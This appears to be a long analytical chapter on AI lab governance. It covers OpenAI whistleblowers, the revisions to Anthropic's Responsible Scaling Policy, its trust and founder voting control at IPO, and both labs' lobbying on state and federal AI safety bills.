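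Kokotajlo had refused to sign so that he would be free to criticise OpenAI, though he no longer had any influence over it. By his own account, the shares he expected to lose made up about 85% of his family's wealth. Few acts in this history are better evidence of sincerity, because he could not have known when he refused that OpenAI would eventually change its policy and let him keep the shares.

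In June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of AI labs, eleven of the thirteen from OpenAI, published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were inadequate because they focus on illegal activity, while no law yet covered many of the risks from AI. They asked companies to stop banning criticism about risks, to tolerate open criticism from staff, and not to punish employees who went public after other channels had failed. They also asked for an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert body.

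The letter addressed a weakness that the board had discovered in November. Directors cannot oversee a chief executive who misleads them if they depend on him for information. An anonymous channel would give them another source, although it would not have helped the board keep the staff.

### What the safety community concluded

Kokotajlo concluded that he should have left earlier. He had begun to consider leaving before the board crisis, and said that Altman's return "sealed the deal". He still thought he had probably done some good at OpenAI. But he warned those who remained that a company's incentives shape what its employees sincerely find reasonable, so that people at each lab conclude that humanity will benefit if their lab wins the race.

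Leike and Schulman seem to have drawn a different lesson than Kokotajlo did. They moved to Anthropic, another frontier lab, whose founders had more control over it and shared more of their concerns. Anthropic had also given a trust outside its management a say in choosing its board. Such arrangements can protect cautious leaders from investors, but they depend on the leaders staying cautious, and they don't stop employees from leaving.

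Others put more hope in law. Kokotajlo said that the plan in 2022 had been for labs to test for long-term risks and promise how they would respond to dangerous results, and for governments to model legislation on those promises. He called OpenAI's later opposition to regulation "a betrayal of the plan". Unlike OpenAI's board, a law would bind Microsoft too, so employees could not escape it by moving there.

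Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI around the start of 2021, returned in September 2026 as a director of its nonprofit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. But Altman and D'Angelo are the only members of the 2023 board still on the nonprofit's board. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27% of the company's shares, and current and former employees and other investors held 47%.

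In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He joined the board because he believed OpenAI could significantly reduce it if the company "rises to the occasion", including by slowing development if necessary. He also asked the world to judge AI developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify, a sensible request given how little outsiders could see in 2023.

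The OpenAI Foundation says Christiano sits on the committee that oversees safety across OpenAI but is only a non-voting observer on the company's own board. The foundation has eleven directors, so he would need to persuade at least five others to win a vote there.

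## Anthropic's scaling policy, trust and founder votes

In September 2023, two months before OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in which it promised to have specific safeguards in place before training or releasing more dangerous models. It also set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust, through which people outside the company's management choose some of its directors. Both were supposed to keep the lab careful when investors and competitors pushed it to hurry. In 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and, before listing on the stock exchange, gave its founders a majority of the shareholders' votes.

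### How the first policy worked

In the first version of the policy, Anthropic (2023) defined a catastrophe as large-scale devastation caused directly by an AI model, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. ASL-1 covered harmless systems such as chess programs. ASL-2 covered the chatbots of the time, which might give some information about weapons, but not reliably enough to be useful.

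A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks. It would also reach that level if it completed half the tasks in a test for early signs that it could copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic left ASL-4 undefined but promised to define it before training any ASL-3 model.

Each level required its own safeguards. Before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic had to secure the model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, well enough that criminals and terrorists would probably fail to steal them. It could release the model only if world-class experts, after attacking its defences for dozens of hours on each dangerous topic, failed to get seriously dangerous help from it.

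A model can cross a danger threshold between tests during training, so Anthropic built in a margin. It planned to test after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of computing power that also counts better training methods. The tests would trigger at about a sixth of the effective compute at which a model became dangerous. A model that narrowly avoided the trigger would therefore be tested again after at most fourfold growth, before the roughly sixfold growth that would make it dangerous.

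Anthropic committed to stop training if a test triggered and the safeguards were not ready. It said it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to make them safe. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, calls this promise "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the RSP. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

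In a footnote to its scaling policy, Anthropic wrote that if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, this "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". The only exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, when Anthropic might loosen the rules substantially after consulting governments.

Keeping this promise could have required Anthropic to pause while rivals moved ahead, which would have been very expensive. But Anthropic itself judged whether a model had crossed a threshold, and its board could change the policy after consulting the trust.

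### The policy in use

Anthropic first revised the RSP in October 2024. It lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six and dropped the sixfold margin, because nobody could yet predict a model's abilities that precisely. Anthropic also disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late, a minor lapse. More seriously, it had run some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, which can make a model look safer than it is. Anthropic thought the risk of this was low.

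In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was still a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. That month, Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time. They included classifiers, programs that screen users' questions and the model's answers for help with chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic says it developed these to comply with the policy, so the policy did change what the company built. It also says their cost was reasonable.

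The higher levels would have been much harder to meet. Under the 2025 version, a model that could dramatically speed up AI development would have needed protection against theft by governments. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached an earlier threshold, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. But it said that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult", and two weeks later it replaced the policy.

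### What became of the promise to pause

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February. First, its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. Second, governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped, as politicians turned their attention to competition and growth. Third, one company might be unable to meet the highest standards alone. A report by the research organisation RAND had judged security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

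The new version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separated what it would do alone from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it said it could not commit to following unilaterally.

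The general promise to pause disappeared. Anthropic now commits itself to delay development and deployment in only two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, which it defined in February as one that could compress two years of AI progress into one:

- Anthropic has such a model, or will soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It must then make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, and delay until it can, but only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead.
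- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind. It must then match their safety, and delay until it does.

Neither commitment covers a close race in which at least one competitor has weak safeguards. This is probably the most likely kind of race, and the one in which a promise to pause would set Anthropic back the most. Anthropic remains free to pause in that case, as it clarified in April. By July, its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, then in version 3.4, included a statement that the company "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even outside the two situations. A promise to consider pausing is much weaker than the promise Anthropic made in 2023.

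Anthropic was fairly open about the change. According to Firstpost, it told Business Insider that it would no longer abide by its commitment to pause, and blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. It said it had considered keeping the old wording and defining ASL-4 so loosely that any model would comply, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

Version 3.0 also newly requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals the company describes as public targets rather than hard commitments. In the Risk Reports, Anthropic must acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk from other developers' models. If a decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models are dangerous anyway, both the board and the trust must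 explicitly approve the report. Anthropic is required to get an outside review only if a report covers a highly capable model and the company has removed important information from the public version.

### The charge of broken commitments

Critics have called Anthropic untrustworthy because of such changes. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider any lab's safety commitments worthless. He also asked why anyone else should make the commitment if Anthropic could not. This question is difficult for Anthropic because it counts it as a success that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months of the first RSP, and they may now follow it in loosening them.

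The older charge that Anthropic had promised not to advance the frontier depends on second-hand accounts of what its leaders told people. The changes to the RSP are public, and the company has explained most of them.

| Earlier commitment | Later change | Anthropic's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Pause whenever safeguards lag (2023) | Only two situations require a delay (February 2026) | Pausing alone could let the least careful developers set the pace |
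| Don't excuse its own risk by pointing to rivals' models (2023) | It may count rivals' risk when justifying its own (February 2026) | The total risk from all developers is what matters to society |
| Test every three months, with a sixfold margin (2023) | Six months, with no fixed margin (October 2024) | Frequent tests were rushed, and nobody can yet predict the right margin |
| Define ASL-4 before training ASL-3 models (2023) | Dropped (March 2025) | Dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels, so it will review all thresholds at each upgrade |
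| Protect ASL-3 models from theft by most insiders (2024) | No required protection from sophisticated insiders (May 2025) | Few employees could steal a model, and misuse by ordinary users is the larger danger |
| Plan finances for a pause (2023) | Absent from version 3.0 (February 2026) | None in its announcement of version 3.0 |
| Show complete Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance (February 2026) | At least 200 employees see them (July 2026) | Some information is too sensitive to share widely in a growing company |

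Several of these answers are reasonable. A rushed test is worse than a slower, better one, and a company that has grown quickly has good reason to limit who sees its secrets. Anthropic also said from the start that it would update the policy, and it published each new version. But GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from outside the company, confirms that the earlier versions contained a commitment to pause, as the critics say.

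The first two changes in the table are the most serious, and Anthropic's explanation for them is incomplete. The company had competitors in 2023 too, and its founders had always argued that others would build dangerous AI anyway. Yet it promised to pause without making this conditional on what others did. Anthropic says it had hoped that governments would see the danger by the time models reached the higher levels. That is believable, but it means the promise relied on an assumption the public could not see. The only exception Anthropic had announced was for an extreme emergency, but in February it cited ordinary competition as a reason for the changes.

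Anthropic mostly loosened the rules about what it must do and tightened those about what it must disclose. Each time, it argued that the new version was better for safety, and the largest change allowed it to continue just as keeping the old promise was about to become expensive. Sincere people whose interests influence their judgement would probably act this way. Plain self-interest explains the record less well, because a company that used safety only as advertising would be unlikely to announce so clearly that it was withdrawing its best-known promise.

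### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

The trust is supposed to have five trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic and with expertise in areas such as AI safety, national security and public policy. Neil "Buddy" Shah, a global health leader, chairs it. Anthropic said when it announced the trust in 2023 that it had chosen the first trustees and that they would elect their successors.

The trust holds a special Class T share that lets it elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors. In September 2026 the board had seven seats, one of them vacant, so a majority would be at least four. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trust does not run the company and cannot dismiss Dario Amodei directly. The trust would have to elect directors willing to dismiss him. Those directors would then face the problem that defeated OpenAI's board, whose staff threatened to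 leave with their chief executive.

The trust has less power over the RSP. The board approves changes to the policy "in consultation with" the trust, so the trustees had no veto over the removal of the promise to pause. They could have replaced directors who voted for it, but only by starting an open conflict with the company. In April 2026 Anthropic gave them smaller powers that are easier to use. They can now request an outside review of a Risk Report, the reviewers need their approval, and the company must brief them regularly. The briefings give the trustees the kind of information OpenAI's directors lacked in 2023, but it still comes from the company they are supposed to oversee.

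Shareholders may be able to override the trust. In its 2023 announcement, Anthropic described a "failsafe" that would let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The company called the trust an experiment and wanted a way to correct it if it failed. Under such a provision, the trust's independence depends on the largest shareholders and on who controls their votes.

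### The founders' share

Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) cites a September 2026 report by The Information that Anthropic was asking its shareholders to give the founders 50.1% of the votes on most corporate matters, an arrangement modelled on one at the software company Palantir. Anthropic then included the arrangement in its prospectus, which a company must file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before selling shares to the public.

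The shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November. Anthropic was worth $2.01 trillion at the start of trading, the largest listing on record, according to The Korea Times' *What to know about Anthropic's massive IPO* (2026). Its stock has five classes, which International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* lists from the prospectus:

| Class | Holder | Votes |
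|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, together 49.9% on general matters |
| F | Founder LLC, a company whose members are the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters, from a single share |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
| E | Employees who are not co-founders | Votes on a few limited matters |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires them |

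Each founder has one vote in Founder LLC, and the majority decides how to cast the LLC's entire 50.1% of the shareholder vote. Any four of the seven can therefore decide a general shareholder vote, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* notes. Benjamin Mann, who has worked at Anthropic since January 2021 and is often called a co-founder, is not a member of the LLC.

The founders' voting share also lets them fill the board seats that the trust does not control. If the trust chooses four of seven directors, the founders choose the other three. The trust's four directors can outvote the founders' three if they stay united, while the founders decide the other matters that come before the shareholders.

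The founders also own ordinary shares, which after the listing give each of them about 1.6% of the total votes, or 11.2% for all seven. Together with the 50.1% from their special share, this gives them about 61% if they vote alike. Suppose that changing the trust without its consent required two-thirds of the votes, and that the special share counted. The other shareholders could not reach two-thirds against the founders, while the founders would need only about one in seven of the remaining votes to reach it. The two-thirds threshold is invented, but the founders would have an advantage under any rule that counts their special share. They could protect the trust from other shareholders, but they would also be best placed to weaken it.

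If fewer than three founders remain in the LLC for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which the company cancels the special share without paying for it. Once most founders have gone and the share no longer exists, the board will divide into three groups serving three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. This slows a hostile takeover, because a buyer cannot replace the whole board in one year. The trust's share might also pass to somebody who doesn't support Anthropic's mission. The directors would still have to follow the company's rules on public benefit, but they would owe their seats to the new holder.

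### Protection from shareholders or from oversight

In its prospectus, Anthropic justified the founders' votes by describing the seven as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The company also warned investors that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with their financial interests. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' profits against the public good, but other shareholders could still elect directors who favour profit unless the founders hold a majority of the votes.

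A defender of the founders' voting power can argue that it limits pressure from shareholders. Anthropic also warned in the prospectus that the damage from a catastrophic AI incident might be too large to insure, but most of that damage would fall on other people, so investors who own a small part of many companies may still prefer speed. If the founders one day want to delay a profitable model, a fund that manages people's savings cannot remove them for it. The founders also share power more widely than many technology executives do, because Dario Amodei has one vote in seven and the others can overrule him.

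Critics can reply that the trust already protected the mission from shareholders, since it chose most of the board. The founders' share of the votes adds control of the remaining seats and of general shareholder votes, including votes on an unwanted takeover. It also leaves outside investors unable to discipline the founders if they abuse their position. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, relaying a CNBC report, says that the founders' voting power does not depend on how much of the company they own and that issuing more shares does not dilute it. Anthropic told investors that no public company had a directly comparable structure.

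Because the trust can elect most of Anthropic's board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and does not require it to have a fully independent committee to nominate directors. Anthropic used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chair of its board, on that committee. She cannot choose the directors whom the trust elects, but she now helps select some of the other directors who will supervise her and her brother.

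Both readings depend on how much one trusts these seven people. They have stayed together for more than five years, and the structure would serve the public well if they remained careful. But they founded and run the company that calls them "distinctly equipped", and its board withdrew the company's main promise of restraint seven months before the plan for their votes became public. In 2017 Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that a lab should not depend on one man's good intentions when it could be designed not to. Seven founders with a trust above them are safer than one founder, but the structure still relies on good intentions more than it needs to. Anthropic could have reduced this reliance by giving the trust a veto over changes to the RSP, without giving ordinary shareholders more power.

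The listing may also make a pause harder. Anthropic is unprofitable, has $6.2 billion in debt, and needs a lot of money for more computing power. The founders' votes prevent shareholders from dismissing them, but investors can still sell their shares or refuse to buy new ones. Anthropic had promised in 2023 to keep its finances ready for a pause. Without that promise, the founders could have the legal right to stop training but be unable to afford it.

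### Wealth and the pledge to give it away

Each founder held roughly 240 million Class A shares before the listing and offered 3,378,378 of them for sale, about 1.4%, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* and a second article from the same newspaper. Dario Amodei's remaining shares make up 3.2% of Class A. At the opening valuation, 3.2% of the whole company would be worth about $64 billion, but his shares would be worth somewhat less because the business partners' shares are not Class A. The other founders have similar stakes, so the seven together may own more than $400 billion in shares.

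The founders have pledged to give 80% of their equity to charity, according to a summary in The Straits Times that the newspaper labels as AI-generated. If they do, each would keep up to about $13 billion. The donation would be one of the largest charitable gifts in history, and very few people who wanted only to be rich would make it. But $13 billion is still an enormous fortune, and the founders give up nothing until they donate the money. Because their shares gain value as Anthropic grows, they also have a personal reason to favour growth, and the pledge adds a charitable one.

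Anthropic's founders could give away most of their wealth and still control the company's general shareholder votes. Their 50.1% of those votes does not shrink as they donate shares, although The Information reported that at least three of them must keep some minimum number of shares. Dario Amodei also holds irrevocable proxies that let him vote 4.6 million shares owned by donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts that pay out grants on a donor's advice.

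The pledge is good evidence against the simplest accusation, that the founders talk about safety to get rich. It is much weaker evidence about whether they want power, because they can keep the pledge without giving up any control of Anthropic.

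## Lobbying for AI laws and the charge of regulatory capture

Anthropic and OpenAI (in its Charter) have both said that being at the frontier gives a lab influence it could not have from outside. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, writes that much of Anthropic's stated strategy has rested on the idea that leading in AI earns "a seat at the table in Washington". By their own account, then, labs seek a frontier position partly to shape the rules, and the dispute is about whom those rules would serve.

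### How regulatory capture works

Regulatory capture means shaping regulation to serve the regulated industry, or some firms in it, over the public. One way to do this is to support rules that burden competitors more. A large company can gain from a law that costs it money if it keeps others out of the market. *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025) gave Anthropic's annualized revenue as $7 billion. If a law required tests and reports costing $10 million a year, Anthropic would spend about 0.14% of that revenue on them, while a start-up with revenue of $50 million would spend 20%.

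Capture can also work through weak rules. Large companies may support a mild national law because it overrides stricter state laws. Such a law would also benefit their competitors but leave the public less protected. Auditors can become too lenient if the companies they inspect choose and pay them.

A sincere safety advocate might support many of the same laws, since safety tests cost money. But we would expect a sincere company to support exemptions for firms too small to create the danger, and to back rules while they are unpopular. It should also accept the government's power to stop the company's models, even though officials might misuse that power.

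### The companies' positions on the main bills

In 2024 California legislators considered SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener covering models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have needed a safety plan, a way to shut the model down and outside audits, and the state could have sued them. In a letter that July, Anthropic asked legislators to remove most enforcement that applied before harm occurred and to rely more on liability afterwards. Legislators made some of the changes, and Amodei then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though he was not certain. Altman had told Musk in 2015 that OpenAI would aggressively support all regulation, but the company opposed SB 1047, arguing that such rules belonged to the federal government and that the bill could drive talent out of California. Newsom vetoed the bill.

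Anthropic's conduct looks more like self-protection than an attempt to burden start-ups, few of which could spend $100 million on one model. It asked for weaker enforcement, which a company that wanted strict rules as a barrier to competitors would be unlikely to do.

In 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. OpenAI had asked the White House that March for relief from state laws in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. Amodei opposed the moratorium in the New York Times, calling it "far too blunt an instrument", according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*. He wanted a federal law requiring developers of powerful models to publish how they test for serious risks. Anthropic already published this, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had similar policies, so the law would have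 required little change from these three companies and more from a large developer that published less. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

California then passed SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols. Anthropic endorsed the bill, but OpenAI did not and asked Newsom to let companies comply by following federal or European rules instead. During the debate, OpenAI also subpoenaed Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, a small advocacy group that supported the bill. Calvin said the subpoena demanded his messages about SB 53, and he called it intimidation. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was funding its critics.

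New York's RAISE Act is similar to SB 53. In June 2025 Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who leads its policy work, criticised an early version as too broad and warned that large fines for technical violations could hurt smaller companies. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a narrower version in December, and both labs welcomed it but still asked for a federal law. Amodei later listed RAISE among the laws Anthropic had helped to pass, which somewhat overstates the company's support, given Clark's earlier criticism.

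OpenAI and Anthropic published proposals for federal AI law in June 2026. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes OpenAI's suggestion of a "reverse federalism", in which Congress would copy the main provisions of SB 53, RAISE and Illinois's SB 315 into federal law, then override state laws. Anthropic asked for stronger federal powers and said that Congress should override state laws only if the federal law was at least as strong as its proposal.

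| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Effect on the two labs | Effect on smaller rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (2024) | Sought weaker enforcement, then gave cautious support | Opposed it | Audits, a shutdown capability and possible lawsuits | Little for those spending under $100 million to train a model |
| Ten-year moratorium (2025) | Opposed it | Had sought relief from state laws | Would have saved them the cost of state rules | Would have saved them the same kind of cost |
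| SB 53 (2025) | Supported it | Did not endorse it | Public safety plans and incident reports, close to existing practice | Main duties begin at $500 million in revenue |
| RAISE Act (2025) | Criticised an early version, supported the final one | Welcomed the final version | Similar to SB 53 | Similar to SB 53 after amendments |
| Labs' own federal proposals (June 2026) | Outside evaluation and a power to block models | Copy state laws, then override the states | Anthropic's would add large fines and possible blocking; OpenAI's would add less | Anthropic's would exempt most; OpenAI's effect depends on which state exemptions it keeps |

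A draft in Congress of the Great American AI Act included a three-year override of state laws on AI model development, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed on frontier safety, but thought it would do more harm than good unless Congress narrowed the override. In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, and critics later judged Anthropic's draft against it.

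### Sacks's accusation and Amodei's answer

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's AI adviser, made the best-known accusation of capture in October 2025. Responding to a talk Clark had just published about his fear of advanced AI, Sacks said Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed the company for state laws that he said were damaging start-ups. 404 Media scorned both sides in *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*, calling Clark's talk "self-serving sci-fi speculation". Reid Hoffman, who had helped pay OpenAI's staff during the 2017 dispute, defended Anthropic (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

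On 21 October Amodei published a reply that did not name Sacks. He said Anthropic preferred one national standard but supported SB 53 because Congress was moving too slowly. The law exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He added that harming start-ups made no sense because tens of thousands of them used Anthropic's products. He spent much of the reply describing where he agreed with the Trump administration, and he cited Anthropic's $200 million contract with the Department of War.

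The exemption is a good answer to the charge about start-ups, because a company trying to crush small rivals would be unlikely to propose exempting them. His point about customers is weaker. Anthropic could want more start-ups that buy Claude and fewer that train competing models, though SB 53 does little harm to either kind.

Sacks could still be partly right about larger rivals. Anthropic had built much of its reputation on publishing safety policies, so laws that require them favour its way of working. But any company that asks for a law requiring what it already does voluntarily will have this advantage, even if it is sincere.

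### Political spending

Anthropic and OpenAI each spent about $3 million on federal lobbying in 2025. Anthropic spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026). Some of Anthropic's lobbying had a plainly commercial purpose. The magazine reports that the company spent at least $90,000 in California over a year to promote policies that favour data centres.

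Election spending was much larger. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped start Leading the Future, a political fund opposed to strict state AI laws, with commitments of more than $100 million. Brockman and his wife gave it $25 million that year, and the same amount to a fund supporting Trump. These were personal gifts, so they are better evidence of Brockman's views than of OpenAI's policy. Leading the Future first targeted Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress.

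In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safety rules. Meta put $65 million into politics and later withdrew $25 million of it, according to a report by the journalist Teddy Schleifer reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

Anthropic's gift set it directly against a much richer fund and a White House that disliked the company's policies. That is some evidence of sincerity, but the money could also buy Anthropic influence over the law it expected Congress to pass. The amounts alone don't show whether a donor wants to protect the public or itself.

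### Policy on the AI Exponential

In June 2026 Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the time for voluntary disclosure had passed. He said Anthropic had favoured transparency laws in 2023 and 2024 because nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take, and detailed rules might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. Claude Mythos Preview, a model that found thousands of serious software flaws, had since convinced him that the danger was clear enough for binding regulation.

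Amodei compared frontier AI to aircraft, which the Federal Aviation Administration can ground. Under his proposal, a qualified outside body would test models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. He also wanted protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". He thought stronger measures might soon be necessary if AI became more like nuclear material than aircraft.

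The accompanying proposal, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, applies these duties only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers commonly estimate this number as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, the short pieces of text a model learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens would need 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.7 × 10¹³ ≈ 1.02 × 10²⁵ operations, just above the threshold. SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher.

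A developer would also have to earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. The spending test would cover a well-funded newcomer with hardly any sales, while SB 53's revenue test exempts such a company from the law's main duties. Covering these newcomers is sensible if danger depends on what a company can build, but it would also place the duties on the challengers most likely to catch up with Anthropic.

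Under the proposal, fines would depend on worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations. At a hypothetical rate of 1%, Anthropic would have faced a fine of $70 million on its October 2025 revenue, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation under SB 53. The proposal could therefore have cost Anthropic a great deal, especially if the government blocked one of its models.

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that opponents would again accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai interpreted the proposals partly as a way to build credibility and strengthen the company's market position. The proposals could do both, since customers and investors may prefer a company that seems ready for regulation.

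### The objection from makers of open-weight models

Some companies publish their models' weights so that anyone can download, run and alter them. Meta released its widely used Llama models this way. In November 2025 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of using doubtful studies to frighten people, with the aim of getting such open models "regulated out of existence".

His worry has a technical basis. Anthropic runs Claude on computers it controls, so it can screen requests, correct mistakes and withdraw the model. A developer that publishes its model's weights loses those options, because users can remove the safeguards and no court can recall every copy. A rule that requires lasting protection against misuse may therefore be expensive for Anthropic and impossible for an open-weight developer to follow. Exempting small companies does not help Meta or a well-funded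 Chinese lab.

Amodei returned to the issue in July 2026, days after the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. He said that Anthropic had never asked for a ban and that capable open models could be a public good if they were safe. He did not accept that openness always helps defenders more than attackers. With biological weapons, for example, one attacker may need only a recipe, while a defence may take years to develop. He asked for the same safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, whether or not their developers published the weights.

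Applying the same test to every model could still burden open models more, as LeCun feared. But this may reflect a real difference in risk, because a developer cannot correct a dangerous mistake in weights it has already published. The fairest rule would restrict only abilities that tests had shown to be dangerous, leaving most open models alone. Amodei's position is close to this, although his company would gain customers if its open competitors failed the tests.

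### The leaked draft bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The company confirmed that the bill was based on its June proposal. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* reports that developers' duties under the bill would include publishing safety plans and reports on new models, protecting whistleblowers, and reporting serious incidents to the Department of Commerce.

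Independent evaluators would regularly examine each lab and its models. The evaluators would register with Commerce but could certify themselves as qualified, because the draft contained no licensing system. Labs could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, warned that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits" at the lowest price. A careless lab could then choose the most lenient evaluator.

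The draft would override state rules on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, and so replace most of SB 53, RAISE and SB 315. States would keep their child-safety and civil-rights laws (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Hashim writes that the draft would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department could not write new standards for evaluators or for safe models, so only Congress could strengthen the rules. That is a surprising choice for Anthropic, whose co-founder Clark had recently said that full recursive self-improvement might arrive the following year.

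The government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Automated AI research, the fourth danger in the June proposal, would not be a sufficient reason by itself.

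Suppose an evaluator found that a model could help amateurs make a dangerous virus. If it judged the risk imminent, the evaluator would have 72 hours after finishing its assessment to tell Commerce. Commerce would then have to prepare its own case and persuade a federal judge in Washington, D.C. The judge would decide "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluator, and would have to consider the harm a ban would do to the developer, its users and the public. The developer could argue that the danger was not imminent because no known attacker was about to use the model. The government might then have to wait for evidence of an actual plot, by which time it could be too late to stop the model.

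Anthropic said it took the thresholds for damage and deaths from California law. But California uses them to define the risks a company must assess and disclose, while the draft used them to determine when the government could stop a model. A high threshold does much more harm in the second case. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that no incident the leading labs had recently disclosed had caused damage on that scale.

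One strength of the draft was that it allowed a court to stop a lab from using a dangerous model internally. Hashim also thought its provisions on security and escaped models improved on the FRONTIER Act. Bullock called it "pretty reasonable" and said Anthropic had done more than other frontier labs by proposing it. He still considered it weaker than FRONTIER, which gave regulators strong powers to write rules and stop a model in an emergency.

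Critics also compared the draft with Anthropic's promises. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* quotes the company's June statement that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate". Bores pointed out that the draft was weaker than the June proposal and, in places, than existing state law. By Anthropic's standard, it should not have overridden the states.

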